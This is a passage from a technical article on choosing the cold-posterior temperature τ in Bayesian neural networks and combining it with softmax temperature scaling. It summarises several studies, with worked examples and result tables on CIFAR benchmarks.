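In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best T for the averaged predictions was below 1. They suggest that a related mechanism causes the cold posterior effect. That mechanism can't be the whole cause, because lowering τ also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, and applying a softmax temperature to averaged predictions never changes the predicted class.

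### Choosing τ for prediction

The most direct way to choose τ is a validation sweep: run the inference at several temperatures, average the predictions at each, and keep the τ with the best score on held-out data. Cheng and colleagues advise choosing an inference method first, then tuning τ this way, and then comparing simple priors.

A sweep is expensive because each τ needs its own posterior. Ng and colleagues replace it with one ordinary training run and one sampling run:

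1. Train the weights and the exponent 1/τ together on the training set, using the renormalised likelihood. (Without renormalisation, the exponent would run off to 0.)
2. Check the likelihood of the validation data at regular intervals, and keep the exponent from the best check.
3. Sample weights from the posterior at that τ.

On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, this method and a sweep over nine temperatures both reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 88.4% at τ = 1. Without augmentation, both reached 89.9%, compared with 89.1%. The method was about eight times faster than the sweep for classifiers and four times faster for small regression networks.

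Ng and colleagues also tried the even simpler method of training a network, fitting T in the usual way, and using that value as τ.

| CIFAR-10 | How τ was chosen | τ | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | T fitted after training | 0.57 | 89.9% | 0.317 |
| No augmentation | Fitted with the weights | 0.10 | 89.9% | 0.317 |
| Augmentation | T fitted after training | 0.62 | 90.5% | 0.286 |
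| Augmentation | Fitted with the weights | 0.08 | 92.8% | 0.232 |

With augmentation, the borrowed T was a poor choice of τ. T measures how far one network's confidence is from its accuracy, which doesn't determine how widely the posterior should spread. Here T was below 1, so the network was underconfident. For an overconfident network, T would be above 1, and using it as τ would warm the posterior when it probably needs cooling.

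A weakness of the joint fit is that the fitted exponent can vary widely between runs. Without augmentation, it averaged 10.4 over five runs, with a standard error of 9.5. We would expect this if larger last-layer weights can have the same effect as a larger exponent. The predictions were still good, so quite different values of τ must have worked about equally well.

The method has theoretical support for linear regression with Gaussian noise, but Ng and colleagues have no such guarantee for neural networks. In the one-weight regression from earlier sections, a cold posterior has variance τ/11 and the renormalised model has noise variance τ, so the predictive variance at x = 1 is 12τ/11. Fitting τ to the prediction errors of a single weight ignores the factor of 12/11, which makes τ only about 9% too high.

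The choice of τ can also depend on how many networks are sampled. Wilson and Izmailov consider ten draws from a standard normal distribution in ten million dimensions. The average of the draws lies about 1,000 units from the true mean of zero. Sampling at τ = 0.01 would reduce that distance to about 100. So when samples are few, a low τ can give a better estimate of an average over the *ordinary* posterior. The example averages weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network averages predictions, so the size of the benefit in practice is unclear.

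### When τ barely matters

Even if the model is correct, the best τ for a particular dataset is rarely 1. Ng and colleagues show this for measurements from a normal distribution. Suppose the true mean is 0, the known variance is 1, and the prior on the mean is a standard normal. After 100 measurements, the cold posterior has variance τ/101. Its predictions are best when that variance equals the squared distance between the posterior mean and the true mean. The best τ is 0.25 if the sample mean is 0.05, and 4.0 if it is 0.2. The analyst doesn't know the true mean, so they can't tell which case applies.

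They also lose almost nothing by using τ = 1, because in both cases the best τ lowers the expected NLL by less than 0.0003. Ng and colleagues cite a general formula for the expected NLL on new data after n training examples:

best achievable NLL + [ν + (λ − ν)τ] / n + smaller terms

Here λ and ν are constants that depend on the problem, and ν can also depend on τ. For a correct model with d parameters that meets the standard regularity conditions, both equal d/2, so τ cancels and leaves d/(2n). With ten parameters and 1,000 examples, the added loss from not knowing the parameters is 0.005 at any fixed τ.

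McLatchie and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by other means, according to Ng and colleagues. McLatchie's group found that once the sample is moderately large and the posterior has concentrated, lowering τ beyond a certain point hardly improves the NLL. Neither result extends to large neural networks, for which λ and ν are generally unknown. τ clearly does matter on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy gap is more than four points.

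### When the data choose τ

Most theorems about tempered posteriors assume that τ is fixed in advance. Ray and colleagues let it depend on the data in any way. They motivate their theorems with simulations in which the outcome depends on three inputs and the noise variance is 1. The fitted regression leaves out the most important input, which raises the true error variance to 2, but still assumes a variance of 1.

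Ray and colleagues compared several ways of choosing τ for sample sizes n of 100, 1,000 and 5,000. SafeBayes and cross-validation on the squared error of the posterior mean both gave a τ that stayed roughly constant as n grew. Cross-validation on the log probability of each left-out point gave a τ that grew roughly in proportion to n.

A wide posterior can compensate for the missing noise. With a prior variance of 1 on each of the two coefficients, the average predictive variance is about 1 + 2τ/(n + τ), which reaches the correct value of 2 at τ = n. But at that temperature the posterior mean is only half the least-squares estimate, and the posterior no longer narrows as n grows. Estimating the noise variance would be a better solution.

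Their theorems set limits on such choices. If τ grows more slowly than n, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate under standard conditions, but it generally does not if τ grows in proportion to n. If τ shrinks to 0, the posterior collapses onto that estimate.

Some methods switch between these extremes. In the simulations, log-probability cross-validation and a single train-test split could choose either τ = 0 or a τ that kept growing with the sample size. The probability of choosing τ = 0 didn't vanish in larger samples. Of two analysts with equally good datasets, one could therefore report no uncertainty and the other a great deal. The guarantees cover this mixture of outcomes, but they assume a fixed number of parameters, so they don't justify tuning τ for a deep network.

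### Choosing τ for the parameters

Other rules aim at a useful posterior over the parameters and don't try to improve predictions. Ng and colleagues describe two kinds.

Holmes and Walker (2017) choose the temperature τ of a tempered likelihood by matching information gain. They treat 1/τ as a learning rate and set it so that an observation changes the posterior as much, on average, as it would if the model were correct. If the data are noisier than the model assumes, observations change the posterior too much at τ = 1, so the rule raises τ above 1.

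The second kind calibrates credible regions, which are ranges that contain a stated share of the posterior probability. Syring and Martin (2019) tune τ so that a 95% region contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated datasets. "Calibrated" here means that the regions cover the parameter at the stated rate, not that predicted probabilities match outcomes.

Suppose an analyst estimates a mean from 100 measurements, with a flat prior and an assumed variance of 1, when the true variance is 4. The posterior standard deviation is 0.1 but should be 0.2, so the 95% interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time. Setting τ = 4 doubles the interval's width and gives 95% coverage. It does almost nothing for predictions. A 95% prediction interval for the next measurement has 67% coverage at τ = 1 and 68% at τ = 4, because the model still assumes a noise variance of 1. To correct the predictions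 too, the analyst would have to use the renormalised model's noise variance of 4. (Wu and Martin developed a separate method in 2021 that calibrates prediction intervals.)

Coverage is also hard to interpret for network weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every prediction unchanged, so the weights have no unique true setting for a region to contain. These methods also compute the posterior many times, which is impractical for large networks.

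### The best τ depends on the score

In *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, Pitas and Arbel (2023) tested several scores on four datasets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks, fitted a Laplace approximation around each one, and averaged predictions over 100 draws of the weights. As τ approaches 0, this approximation shrinks to the single network at its centre.

Without data augmentation, the coldest posterior almost always had the best accuracy, so drawing different weights didn't help. The best τ for NLL was below, equal to or above 1, depending on the dataset. ECE usually couldn't improve without lowering accuracy, except on images of clothing. Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar with augmentation.

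The accuracy result applies to averages around one trained solution. In the HMC runs by Izmailov and colleagues, which explored the posterior much more widely, the average at τ = 1 beat a single network. The trade-off between accuracy and ECE also arises because a single value of τ is used for both. One could choose a low τ for accuracy and then fit T to improve calibration.

Ng and colleagues report that Fortuin and colleagues' 2022 study, which used sampling, also found that warmer posteriors tend to have lower ECE. The best temperature for recognising unfamiliar inputs followed no general trend. In Ng and colleagues' own experiments, the best τ usually also depended on whether predictions used the ordinary or the renormalised likelihood. A recommended τ is therefore of little use without the score it was chosen to improve and the likelihood used for prediction.

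### Using τ first and T second

The two temperatures can work together in three steps:

1. Sample network weights from the posterior at the chosen τ.
2. Average the networks' class probabilities for each input.
3. Fit T to these averages on held-out labelled data, and apply it to later predictions.

The average has no logits of its own, so one raises its probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them.

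Temperature scaling each network and then averaging the probabilities gives a different result from averaging first. Suppose one network has a gap of 4 between its two logits and another has a gap of 0. Their probabilities for the first class are 0.98 and 0.50. At T = 2, scaling each network first gives 0.88 and 0.50, which average to 0.69. Averaging first gives 0.74, which scaling reduces to 0.63.

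Scaling first can even change the predicted class, as sharpening did in the earlier example with three settings of the weights.

A separate choice is whether to fit T to each network or to their average. Rahaman and Thiery compared the two on CIFAR-100:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Single networks, each with its own T | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
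| Average of unscaled networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Average of individually scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| T fitted to the average | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating each network made the average much worse calibrated, because it removed the overconfidence that had partly offset the effect of averaging. Fitting T to the average gave the lowest NLL, though most of the gain over a single network came from averaging.

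The problem was larger when training data were scarce. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 13.9% for an average of 15 networks, although the Brier score improved. Fitting T to the average on 50 of those images, held out from training, reduced its ECE to 3.2%. Many of these tests used Mixup, which typically makes networks underconfident before averaging, so other ensembles may need less correction.

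Averaging can also worsen calibration in approximate Bayesian methods. SWAG draws weights from a normal distribution fitted to the weights visited during training, and Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off units at prediction time. On CIFAR-100 with Mixup, averaging raised ECE from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG and from 4.9% to 9.1% for dropout.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) found smaller benefits in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, where they trained ensembles of four or eight networks on photographs, graphs, tabular data and news articles. Fitting one shared T to the ensemble's prediction was generally better than fitting a separate T to each network, but the gains were often modest. The shared T improved ECE on three tasks and could make it worse on the graphs. Applying it before or after averaging worked about equally well, since the fitted value adapts to the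 order.

They also tried training all the networks until the *ensemble's* validation NLL stopped improving. Temperature scaling then gave no significant further benefit. This is consistent with the account of averaging, because the networks trained for longer and individually became more overconfident, which offset the confidence lost by averaging.

Fitting a shared T requires data that none of the networks trained on. If each network has a different held-out set, every example is in some network's training data, and the networks' average prediction will look better than it would on new data. In most of Fredsgaard and Schmidt's settings, a common held-out set with 1% to 5% of the data worked best, because larger sets left too little data for training.

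### Comparing methods at their best T

A comparison at T = 1 can favour a method only because its confidence happens to be about right. Suppose one two-class method always gives 95% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while another always gives 75% and is right 78% of the time. Their NLLs are 0.64 and 0.53, so the second looks better. With the best T for each method, the NLLs are 0.50 and 0.53, so the first looks better.

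Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each method's best temperature. To find it without taking data from training, they split the test set in half, fit T on one half and measure log-likelihood on the other. They then swap the halves, and average the results over five random splits.

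Temperature scaling changed some rankings. On ImageNet, giving each network in an ensemble a differently cropped or flipped copy of the test image seemed to worsen the log-likelihood before scaling, but improved it after scaling.

Fitting T also reduced the apparent advantage of Bayesian methods. In most cases on three image architectures, ordinary networks with a fitted T matched variational inference, the Laplace approximation and dropout, which all stay close to one solution. Cyclical Langevin sampling, which visits several solutions, kept a clearer advantage, but an ensemble of the same number of separately trained networks did better.

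Theoretical results for a much simpler model are similar. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) compares a classifier trained in the ordinary way with several Bayesian alternatives. Empirical Bayes was the best calibrated, but choosing the regularisation by classification error and then fitting T gave the lowest test error and a calibration error of about 0.1%, small enough for most uses.

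### Would T recover the gain from a cold posterior?

Fitting T to the averaged predictions can't recover any accuracy gained by lowering τ, such as the gain on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement in NLL fitting T could recover, because a lower τ can improve both the network's ability to tell classes apart and its confidence.

Suppose a two-class classifier that averages predictions over the posterior at τ = 1 is right 88% of the time but always reports 78% confidence. Its NLL is 0.40, and tuning T lowers it to 0.37. If a colder posterior is right 92% of the time and always reports 92% confidence, its NLL is 0.28, so tuning T at τ = 1 gives only about a quarter of the improvement that cooling does. If cooling had raised the confidence to 88% without improving accuracy, tuning T would have given all of the improvement.

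One could measure the split in a real network by refitting T at every τ and comparing the NLLs after scaling. This would also be a sensible way to choose τ when T will be fitted afterwards, for the same reason that Berta and colleagues choose a stopping epoch by its NLL after scaling. The experiments described here don't show how much of the gain would remain after scaling, because Ashukha and colleagues fitted T but compared inference methods instead of values of τ, while Cheng and colleagues varied τ but scored the predictions without fitting T.
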